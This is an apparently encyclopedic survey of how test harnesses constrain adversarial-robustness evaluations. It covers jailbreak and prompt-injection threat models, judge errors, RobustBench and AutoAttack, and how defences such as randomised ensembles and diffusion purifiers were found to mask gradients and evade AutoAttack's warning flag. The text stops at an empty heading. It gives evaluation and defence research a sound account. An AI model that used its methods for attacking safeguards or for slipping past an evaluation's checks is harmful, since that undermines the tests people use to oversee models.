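# How evaluation interfaces limit the attacks that AI robustness tests can run

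## Attacks, threat models and what a test harness lets an attacker do

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone tries to make it fail. Developers and outside researchers estimate it by running a set of attacks on the system and publishing the share that succeed. Software usually runs the attacks and counts the successes, and its design limits the form an attack can take. For example, a program that sends one prompt and records one reply cannot run an attack that unfolds over a conversation. A low success rate can therefore mean that the system is robust or that the test was narrow, and readers cannot tell which from the rate alone.

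### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model makes an error on it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes early cases from 2004, which involved spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective method for neural networks, which uses the model's gradients (how fast its output changes as each part of the input changes) to find a damaging alteration. For image classifiers, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), the standard benchmark for such models, gives an exact definition. If x is an image, y is its correct label and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, then a change δ from Δ succeeds when the classifier's highest score for x + δ goes to a label other than y. One common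 Δ lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255 of its full range.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, formalises this as an attacker taking a harmful request that the model would refuse, transforming it into a different prompt and submitting that prompt. A judge then decides whether the reply fulfils the original request, because the transformed prompt can disguise what the attacker wanted. Current models differ a good deal in how well they resist jailbreaks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reported attacking the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions to see what it would cost to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks,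 but FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

Prompt injection puts instructions into material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against its user. Vassilev and colleagues explain that language models are vulnerable because they receive data and instructions through the same channel. The attacker is a third party who need never talk to the model, and the victim is often the user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists stolen private data, deleted files and unauthorised emails among the possible harms. The attacks are more dangerous against agents, systems in which a language model calls tools and acts on the results. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. By August, criminals were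 developing their own injection tools, according to Underhill (2026) in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, a claim of robustness is often either untestable or trivially false, since an unconstrained attacker could corrupt the model's weights.

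An attacker's goal can be broad or narrow. Someone attacking an image classifier may accept any wrong label, whereas a malware author needs a malicious program to be classified as benign. An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, to black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further by whether the attacker sees the model's scores for every possible output or only the finished text. With either kind of access, Carlini and colleagues advise, a defender should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which security engineers call Kerckhoffs's principle. An attacker's capabilities against a generative system may include sending queries, altering documents that the model will read, tampering with its training data or modifying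 the model.

A threat model also legitimately excludes some attacks. Xu and colleagues cover white-box and black-box attackers but assume that neither can fine-tune the model (train it further) or prefill its answer (write the opening words of the reply). A test under that threat model can therefore omit these attacks. A test is inadequate when it cannot run an attack that its threat model allows.

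### The harness and its interface

A harness is the software that runs attacks against a system and scores the results. Its evaluation interface sets what an attack receives, what it may send and how often, and what counts as success. An attack is expressible in a harness if it can run there unchanged.

A researcher tests a model in RobustBench by calling one function with the model, the name of a dataset and the name of a threat model. The function returns accuracy on ordinary images and robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model still labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The researcher has no settings to tune, which helps make results comparable. Anyone with a fifth attack has to run it separately, though Croce and colleagues invite such evaluations and list the lowest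 robust accuracy that any of them has produced.

Attacks on language models place more varied demands on an interface. Xu and colleagues tabulate 34 jailbreak methods by the access and feedback each one needs. Some need the model's weights. Many need only queries, but each new prompt depends on the model's earlier replies, and several of these build up their effect over a conversation. Others need no feedback from the target, and a harness that submits a fixed list of prompts can run only these. Two harnesses that both offer "multi-turn" testing can still differ in the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker sees hidden policy signals, whether the conversation resets between trials, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, asks testers to report all four.

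### Three sets of attacks

Let T be the set of attacks the threat model allows, H the set expressible in the harness, and R the set testers run. An attack here means a complete strategy, including every retry its budget permits. The budget is the number of queries, turns, attempts or computing hours the attack may use. R always lies inside H. Whether H lies inside T depends on how the testers built the harness.

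For any set of attacks X, write V(X) for the share of test cases on which at least one attack in X succeeds. Adding an attack to X may break further cases and can never repair a broken one. So V(R) ≤ V(H), and if every attack in H also belongs to T,

V(R) ≤ V(H) ≤ V(T).

A robustness test's score is a lower bound on vulnerability. If a test breaks 3% of its cases, the attacker in the threat model can break at least 3% of them, but the true figure could be 80%. Successful and failed attacks therefore carry different weight as evidence. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a mathematical study of attacks by paraphrase, treats a successful attack as unambiguous evidence of vulnerability and recommends reporting failed attacks together with the search that produced them. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defender has to show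 that no attack works.

The inequality holds for the share of cases broken by any attack. It can fail for the share of attempts that succeed, which is also called attack success rate. An attack that breaks 40 of 100 cases, with one attempt per case, has a rate of 40% on both measures. Adding nine useless attacks, each also tried once per case, lowers the rate per attempt to 4%, but the attacker can still break the same 40 cases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) distinguishes the two measures in its account of an automated attacker named Shade. On cyber misuse, influence operations, general harmful content and indirect prompt injection, single attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios.

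Confusing the measures can also distort comparisons between attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined an older jailbreak study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival. The study's method had 392 sampled replies per request in which to succeed, while the rival had one. A model that complies once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of complying at least once in 392 tries, so the two success rates measure different things.

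Robust accuracy, by contrast, can only fall or stay the same as perturbations are added to the test, because each one can only remove images from the set that the classifier gets right every time. Robust accuracy over R is therefore at least as high as over H, which is at least as high as over T when H lies inside T. In that case, a test gives an upper bound on robust accuracy over T. Computing the exact value is intractable in general. Croce and colleagues note that weaker attacks give looser upper bounds, and that certified methods, which prove a lower bound, often fall far below the true value. Even the exact value would be an average over inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

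*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attacker as its true adversarial risk minus the risk measured with that attacker. The paper tested image classifiers of the time with stronger attacks than their original evaluations had used. One defence's score fell from 75% to 0%, and another's fell from 75% to below 10%. A model trained on adversarial examples stayed close to its original 47%, which made it the most robust of the three under these attacks, although its original score was the lowest.

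### How the sets come apart

When an attack belongs to T and cannot run in the harness at all, the result is an exclusion. More testing does not compensate for it, and a formula from Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows why. Suppose a tester wants to tell a dangerous system from an acceptable one. Let q₁ be the probability that one trial elicits harm from the dangerous system, and q₀ the probability for the acceptable one. After n independent trials without harm, the odds that the system is the dangerous one change by a factor of

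[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a single clean trial divides those odds by nine. With harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, a clean run of 520 prompts multiplies them by only 0.77. If the two systems differ only in how they respond to excluded attacks, then q₁ equals q₀ and the factor is exactly 1, so a clean result gives no information about the difference, however large n is.

A test can also miss attacks in H, which the harness allows, because the search was too weak. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that even the best single configuration of an attack missed requests that other settings of the same attack could break. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks through one harness with one judge, and success against GPT-5.1 averaged 29.5% but ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the attack. Six of the attacks never succeeded, so a tester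 who ran only those six would have reported that the model resisted every attack. Finding many successful attacks doesn't guarantee wide coverage either, because they may be the same injection repeated, as Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to 12 published defences for language models. The attack success rates originally reported for most of those defences were near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

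A harness can also run attacks that the threat model rules out. Carlini and colleagues describe a defence whose designers claim robustness to image changes up to a stated size on one measure of distance. An attack that respects a different measure may teach researchers something useful, but it does not refute the claim. Once H extends beyond T, V(R) can exceed V(T), and the score is no longer a lower bound. If H contains all of T, then V(T) ≤ V(H), so robustness to white-box attackers should imply robustness to black-box ones, though not the reverse. But testers only have V(R). Croce and colleagues describe a classifier on which a black-box attack did clearly better than the white-box attacks run before it. Using 30 restarts of the black-box attack, instead of the standard evaluation's single start, cut robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

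Distortion, where an attack runs only in an altered form that changes its strength, is harder to spot because the score is still reported under the attack's name. For example, testers might have to compress a conversation into a single prompt. Testers who cannot compute gradients through a defence might instead craft adversarial images on a similar undefended model and transfer them to the defended one. Uesato and colleagues report a defended classifier that lost almost no accuracy under such a transfer, even though its true accuracy under attack was 0%. Distortion can also make an attack stronger, for example if the harness supplies feedback that a real attacker would never see.

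### A ranking that reverses

Lower bounds are hard to compare, and comparing them can lead to badly wrong conclusions. In an invented example, two systems, A and B, are tested on the same 200 harmful requests. These are the only requests of interest, the search for attacks is exhaustive and the scoring is perfect, so the interface is the only source of error. A conversation can consist of a single prompt, so attacks that use conversations succeed on every request where single-prompt attacks succeed, and possibly on more.

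| System | Requests broken by single prompts | Requests broken by conversations, including single prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 200 (5%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| B | 20 of 200 (10%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

In a harness limited to single prompts, attacks succeed 5% of the time against A and 10% of the time against B, so A appears twice as robust. Against an attacker who can hold a conversation, the rates rise to 15% for A and 12% for B, which makes A the weaker system. The single-prompt test understates the vulnerability of both systems, but it ranks them wrongly because it misses 10 percentage points of A's vulnerability and only 2 of B's.

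Adding more requests of the same kind would make the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it. To compare two systems using a restricted test, we need some reason to think that the restriction hides about the same amount of vulnerability in both, or that any difference is smaller than the measured lead. There is reason to doubt this when a developer has trained one of the models mainly on single-prompt attacks.

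### From a low score to a claim of robustness

People who cite robustness tests commonly argue that because few attacks succeeded in a test, the system withstands that kind of attacker. This inference depends on four premises.

1. The harness can run the attacks that matter. It need not run everything in T, provided that the attacks it excludes would break few additional cases.
2. The attacks that testers ran are near the strongest possible within the harness.
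3. The defence is one that the test can judge.
4. The scoring counts successes correctly.

Write M for the published share of cases broken. The error in reading M as the true vulnerability splits into parts:

V(T) − M = [V(T) − V(H)] + [V(H) − V(R)] + [V(R) − M].

The first bracket is what the interface hides, the second is what a weak search misses, and the third is scoring error. The third can be positive or negative, but the first two cannot be negative when H lies inside T.

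The argument needs a separate premise that the defence is suited to the attacks used, because attacks that are close to optimal against most systems can fail against a particular one. The usual example is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model. An attack's strong results on other classifiers then provide no assurance that it will work on this one. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the evaluation would detect adversarial inputs if the model had any. RobustBench addresses a similar concern by admitting only the kinds of classifier that its standard attacks can handle.

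Scoring an attack is mostly simple for image classifiers, since a label is either right or wrong. For language models, someone has to decide what counts as harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) gives the example of a model that, asked for fake news, writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. Automated judges can disagree about such a reply, depending on whether their criteria cover misinformation. The requests may also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about political activity from a published test set and found only one where compliance would clearly break the policy it was supposed to test.

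Judges also make plain mistakes. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels in a small study, and accuracy ran from 69% to 90%. The judge that did best agreed with people 82% of the time on undefended models and 90% of the time on defended ones, so part of a measured change between the two settings could come from the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation for tests with one reply per request. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then the expected score is

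TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their illustration, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet one scores 0.46 and the other 0.60, only because the errors fall differently. Judge errors distort low rates especially. By the same formula, if a judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures, a system whose true rate is 1% will score about 5.9%, so the published figure can no longer be treated as a lower bound.

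Conversations are harder to judge because a model may refuse the final request after giving away useful information earlier. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, counted an attack as successful only when three judges agreed. Under this rule, measured success rates fell most for the attacks whose own papers had used permissive judges. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely fooled the scorer.

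## RobustBench's rules on which defences may enter

RobustBench restricts defences as well as attacks. Its four standard attacks form a package called AutoAttack, which testers cannot change. H and R are therefore the same set, and any vulnerability these attacks miss belongs to V(T) − V(H), the set of vulnerabilities that only other attacks would reveal. Croce and colleagues try to keep this set small with three rules that admit only the kinds of classifier on which AutoAttack has proved reliable.

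### AutoAttack

By 2020 researchers had broken so many published defences that it was hard to judge a new one without an independent test. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed unreliable evaluations on badly tuned attacks and reliance on a single kind of attack. Even designers who tried to follow published guidelines could get misleading results, so Croce and Hein wanted a test that needed no tuning.

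Most designers at the time used projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack starts at or near the original image and computes the gradient of a loss, a number that rises as the classifier moves away from the correct label. It shifts each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any pixel that has gone too far back within the limit, and repeats. One step is

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign ∇L(xₖ)),

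where L is the loss, η is the step size and P returns the image to the allowed set. The tester has to choose η, and a poor choice can leave the search stuck well below the highest loss.

AutoAttack begins with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that reduces its step size to move from a broad search to a finer one. Its first steps are twice the size of the perturbation limit, so they can cross the whole allowed region. At fixed points in its 100 iterations, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent updates raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last check. It then resumes from the best image so far.

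Auto-PGD runs twice, with different losses. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If a designer multiplies all of a classifier's scores by a large constant, its labels stay the same, but p can come so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. For the other run, Croce and Hein devised a loss that such rescaling does not affect:

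−(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, the maximum is over all other labels, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In AutoAttack, this run targets the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn. The choice of loss can decide the result. On one defence from 2020, robust accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy run and 0% under the other run.

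The FAB ("fast adaptive boundary") attack comes next. It also uses gradients, but it looks for the smallest change that pushes an image over the boundary between two labels, and it succeeds if that change is within the limit. Square Attack comes last and uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and uses the classifier's scores to decide which to keep, for up to 5,000 queries.

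An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, and later attacks skip images already broken to save computing time. Counting any success matters because individual attacks can fail badly on particular classifiers. In Croce and Hein's tests, the cross-entropy run of Auto-PGD was up to 89 percentage points behind the best attack on the same model, and FAB was up to 59 points behind.

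Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with identical settings on 49 deterministic classifiers from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the exception, the designers had used 180 restarts of PGD, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure with far less computation.

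AutoAttack became a standard partly because it has no settings to choose. A designer cannot weaken the test, accidentally or deliberately, by choosing poor settings, and an outsider can repeat it without knowing how the defence works. RobustML, an earlier site, had relied on volunteers to devise attacks, and too few came forward. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, reported that the core AutoAttack papers had about 2,500 citations by the end of 2023. Croce and Hein themselves recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

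### The three rules

RobustBench accepts a classifier only if its gradients with respect to the image are generally non-zero, it involves no randomness, and it runs no optimisation loop while classifying. A defence that breaks any of these rules can make standard attacks fail while remaining easy to fool.

Some defences round pixel values to a few levels. A tiny change to the image then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Attacks that need no gradients still work, but generally less well. A better answer is backward-pass approximation, which researchers usually call BPDA. Suppose that a defence applies a preprocessing step f to the image x and passes the result to a classifier with loss g. By the chain rule, the gradient of g(f(x)) is

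J(x)ᵀ ∇g(f(x)),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. If J is zero or useless, the attacker runs the real f forwards but substitutes the derivatives of a smoother function when computing the gradient. The usual substitute is the identity function, which leaves ∇g(f(x)). This works well if f changes the image only slightly. Someone has to choose a substitute for each defence, however, and Croce and colleagues doubt that anyone could standardise the choice.

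A classifier that adds random noise can give the same image different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy needs a new definition before anyone can measure it. The gradient also varies from run to run. Attackers respond by averaging over the randomness, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). They compute the gradient n times for the same image and follow the mean,

(1/n) Σ ∇Lᵢ(x),

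where Lᵢ is the loss on run i. With n = 20, each step costs 20 times as much. Croce and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging still did not produce a strong enough attack.

Other defences run an optimisation procedure before classifying each image, either to clean up the image or to adjust the classifier's weights. The attacker must then differentiate through every round of that procedure, which takes a great deal of computation and may be impossible. Attacks on such defences have usually needed hand-designed loss functions.

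Croce and colleagues preferred a reliable leaderboard to one open to every defence, and acknowledged "a potential bias in our leaderboard" as a result. They promised to lift the rules if reliable standard tests for the excluded defences appeared. They thought the rule on gradients excluded little of value, since they knew of no competitive defence that relied only on zero gradients. The rule on randomness is a greater limitation because it bars randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the results, and can come with a mathematical guarantee of robustness.

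### A flawed entry and the warning flag

A classifier can satisfy all three rules and still mask its gradients. In 2020 Xiao and colleagues proposed a "k-winners-take-all" network, in which each layer keeps its k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the output jumps and the local gradient is a poor guide to which changes will cause errors. They claimed 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

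In Croce and Hein's tests, the network labelled 79.28% of images correctly without any attack. Auto-PGD reduced this to 39.99% with cross-entropy and to 32.34% with the other loss, while FAB did not reduce it at all. Square Attack, which had the least information, reduced it to 20.44%. The four attacks together, which make up AutoAttack, left 18.50%, and the 30 restarts of Square Attack that Croce and colleagues tried afterwards left 7.40%. AutoAttack had revealed that most of the claimed robustness was false, but its figure was still more than double the final one.

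On a typical CIFAR-10 classifier, Square Attack does several points worse than the gradient attacks. When it does better, the gradients are probably misleading. Croce and colleagues therefore made AutoAttack print a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached. RobustBench then marks the entry as one that may need an adaptive attack. When they published the benchmark in 2021, the network of Xiao and colleagues was the only marked entry.

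The flag depends on Square Attack succeeding where the gradient attacks fail, so a defence that weakens both kinds of attack can get a high score with little or no warning.

### Randomised ensembles

Boytsov and colleagues found such a defence. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier's weights and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples. The training was very light, with at most one pass through the data and a learning rate of around one millionth. The trained denoiser hardly changed the images, and the whole model was differentiable and had no randomness, so it appears to satisfy all three rules.

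The front end nevertheless masked gradients to an unusual degree. One such model classified 91% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy was 88% under ordinary PGD and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks, but Square Attack cut it to 1%. Backward-pass approximation, which replaced the front end with the identity when computing gradients, cut it to 0%. In another check, Boytsov and colleagues raised the perturbation limit until the attacker could replace the whole image. Accuracy should then have fallen to zero but didn't, so the attack must have been failing. The full AutoAttack would still have exposed this model, because it includes Square Attack.

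Boytsov and colleagues removed that safeguard by building ensembles of three models with front ends and picking one at random for each query. Square Attack compares scores before and after a change, but in these ensembles the scores also change because a different model is answering. The best ensembles built on ordinary classifiers kept 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under averaged gradient attacks plus Square Attack, but only 5% under backward-pass approximation. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the figures were 63% and 0% with a smaller perturbation limit.

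An ensemble whose underlying classifiers had been trained on adversarial examples produced the most misleading score. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 90.8%, when the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had 71.1%. Boytsov and colleagues then generated adversarial images against the classifiers with their front ends removed and tested the ensemble on those images. Its accuracy fell to 18.2%. They used 500 images, so the margins of error were under four points.

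RobustBench's rules would have excluded this ensemble, but anyone can run AutoAttack outside RobustBench. Boytsov and colleagues had done so, unaware that it could fail on randomised models. They describe the software's warning about randomness as easy to miss. The warning directs users to a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which contains only Auto-PGD with averaging. Without Square Attack, that version cannot raise the flag for gradient masking.

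Randomness did not defeat AutoAttack without the masking. Boytsov and colleagues also tested random ensembles of three different architectures with no front ends. One ensemble kept 64% accuracy under ordinary PGD but 29% under AutoAttack with averaging, which was about the average for its members under PGD. Croce and Hein had earlier run AutoAttack on nine randomised models and measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all nine. The rule against randomness therefore excludes some classifiers that AutoAttack can test reasonably well, along with others whose robustness it badly overestimates.

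### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024, also relies on randomness. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and takes predictions from several layers of the network. A procedure called CrossMax combines these predictions by rescaling the scores so that no single layer or label dominates, then taking the third-highest rescaled score for each label. The defence did well under AutoAttack. Attacks meant to make the network predict "cat" also produced cat-like features in the image, a property that researchers associate with robust models.

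Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and confirmed its AutoAttack results of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They then plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, where a gradient search soon gets stuck. Holding the random choices fixed largely removed the spikes, and averaging over many runs also smoothed the surface.

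They built a stronger attack in stages:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, on a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% |
| The same, with averaging over randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

Taking the better result from this attack and a modified Auto-PGD gave 10.9%, and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The test used only 100 images, but a drop of about 50 points is far too large to be sampling error. Every technique was already in the literature. Removing CrossMax gave the biggest single improvement, but that step makes sense only for this defence, and no general package would include it.

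The attack in the first version of this critique had a serious bug. It ran in several stages, and each stage applied the perturbation limit to the previous stage's output instead of the original image. The total change could reach ten times the limit, which was outside the threat model, so the results could not refute the original claim. Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack and still broke the defence. They now advise attackers to save the final images and check them with a separate program. An adaptive attack is usually new code for a single defence, so this kind of error is easier to make than with a package that thousands of people have used.

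### Defences that optimise at test time

The most thorough test of the rule against optimisation loops is *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), by Croce, Gowal and colleagues. They attacked nine defences that adjust the image or the model while classifying. They adapted the attack to each defence and also tested each underlying classifier without its defence.

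| Defence (CIFAR-10) | Robust accuracy in original paper | Re-measured | Classifier without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential-equation layer | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Correction of internal activations (smaller perturbations) | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Preprocessing that raises the loss for all labels | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Preprocessing that raises the classifier's confidence | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
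| Purification by self-supervision | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Purification in a single gradient step | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Purification guided by a detector of attacks | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Purification by contrastive learning | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Purification with a score-based generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

All nine defences did worse than their designers had reported and made classification between two and 518 times slower. Four also made the underlying classifier weaker. The defence that raises confidence could not have helped, because it moves each image further towards the label that the classifier already prefers. It only made gradients and scores less useful to the attacker.

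The way AutoAttack returns its results distorted two of the original evaluations by making the attack much weaker. The designers attacked the underlying classifier and then tested the resulting images on the full defence. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if it finds no adversarial version or if the classifier is already wrong. These classifiers were fairly robust, so most of the transferred images had no perturbation. For the differential-equation layer, this procedure gave 60.9% robust accuracy. Auto-PGD gave 52.2%, because it returned its highest-loss image even when the attack on the underlying classifier had failed.

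The most effective attack differed from one defence to the next, which supports not putting such defences through a single automatic test. But Croce, Gowal and colleagues wrote that RobustBench's rules "may unnecessarily limit the development of robust models". Of the nine defences, the score-based model is the best candidate for a useful idea. Its accuracy under attack was well below the claimed figure, but still 33.7% with a classifier that scored 0% on its own.

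### Diffusion purification

Later designers developed that idea with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A diffusion purifier adds random noise to the incoming image to try to drown out the attacker's changes, then removes the noise before classification. This breaks the rule against randomness. The many denoising steps also cause the problem that the rule against optimisation loops was meant to avoid, because computing a gradient through all of them takes a lot of memory.

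The paper on DiffPure, the best-known purifier, uses the adjoint method to avoid storing the chain. This method recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. It is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. The paper reports 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the paper on GDMP, a similar purifier, reports 90.10% after a test that bypassed the diffusion process when computing gradients.

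Neither figure held up when Lee and Kim (2023) re-evaluated the defences in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. They computed gradients through a shortened denoising chain and averaged them over 20 runs. PGD with these gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84% and GDMP's to 24.06%. DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 81.45% under backward-pass approximation. That approximation had worked almost perfectly on Boytsov and colleagues' front end, which hardly changed the image, but it works poorly on a purifier that rebuilds the image from noise.

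Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, computed exact gradients instead. They saved the image at each denoising step and recomputed the step when they needed its derivatives, which takes more time but much less memory. With 20 PGD steps, DiffPure had 55.96% robust accuracy and GDMP had 40.97%. With 200 steps and more averaging, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 48.93%.

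They also found a bug in AutoAttack's version for randomised defences. It counted an image as adversarial after one wrong answer, even though a randomised classifier might label the same image correctly on the next run. Liu and colleagues changed the code to evaluate each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. DiffPure's score then fell from 62.11% to 56.25%.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026) report a slightly lower figure in the most recent re-evaluation of this type of purifier, *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, which combined exact gradients with Auto-PGD and 20-fold averaging.

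| Evaluation of DiffPure-type purification | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original designers | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Liu and colleagues, 20 steps | Exact | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues, 200 steps | Exact | 48.93% |
| Lee and Kim, 200 steps | Shortened chain | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 45.69% |

The studies used different samples of images, so differences of a point or two mean little. But a long search with approximate gradients beat a short one with exact gradients, so exactness was not all that mattered. Du and colleagues also averaged the purifier's predictions over 50 runs to remove most of the randomness. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 89.00% to 93.33%, while robust accuracy fell to 42.75%.

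*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites the 46.84% result, then a further decrease to 16.8% once the evaluation controls the randomness.

However, the comparison in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* mixes two threat models. The 16.8% comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the exact random numbers that a smaller purifier would use. When the attacker did not have those numbers, the same purifier kept 47.27%. White-box access does not normally include them, though an attacker might learn them if the random seed leaked.

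Strong tests of purifiers still take a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack with approximate gradients failed against a diffusion purifier, leaving 69% accuracy. A second attack succeeded, giving a worst-case accuracy estimate of 14.1% on 64 images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly, but it took two high-end graphics processors two days. Purifiers also sometimes spoil images that nobody has attacked, and these random errors complicate such estimates.

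Some designers still use weaker gradients for this reason. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, acknowledges that the adjoint method is inexact and uses it where computing full gradients is infeasible. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) more strictly tests purifiers for web pages that AI agents read as images. It computes exact gradients through every denoising step and checks whether the attack ran for long enough. On 20 pages, a longer attack lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, so the original attack had stopped too early on the second.

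### False claims and the focus on adversarial training

There is a strong case for the rules, because without them an ensemble with a true robust accuracy of at most about 18% could have led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard by almost 20 points. AutoAttack also overestimated the robust accuracy of the excluded defences, by at least 73 points for that ensemble, 51 for Ensemble Everything Everywhere and 17 for DiffPure. The ensemble scored far above DiffPure under AutoAttack but well below it under adaptive attacks, so applying the same correction to every score could not have fixed the ranking.

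The rules may also have steered researchers towards adversarial training. Croce and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best entries were all variants of it. Designers who work on purification or randomised smoothing cannot earn a place on the leaderboard, however good their defences are, so the leaderboard cannot show whether those defences would have done better.

The timing suggests that the rules reinforced this focus more than they created it. In 2020, Croce and Hein had already found variants of adversarial training to be the most robust, in a study that included randomised defences. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all other empirical defences had been broken. Work on purification has continued into 2026 despite the rules. Liu and colleagues improved DiffPure from 48.93% to 55.76% under their longer attack by training its diffusion model on adversarial perturbations, so this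 progress outside the leaderboard also drew on adversarial training.

A high rank on RobustBench is therefore good evidence that a classifier is more robust than other eligible ones, but weak evidence that its general approach is better than the excluded ones. Exact gradients have made a standard test for purifiers more feasible than it was in 2021, but computing time is still a serious obstacle. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight graphics processors to run their longer attack on 1,024 ImageNet-sized images.

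## RobustBench's fixed perturbation size and type

Each of RobustBench's adversarial leaderboards also limits attackers to one type of image perturbation, up to a fixed maximum size. A score therefore measures robustness only to perturbations of that type, up to that size.

### Norm bounds

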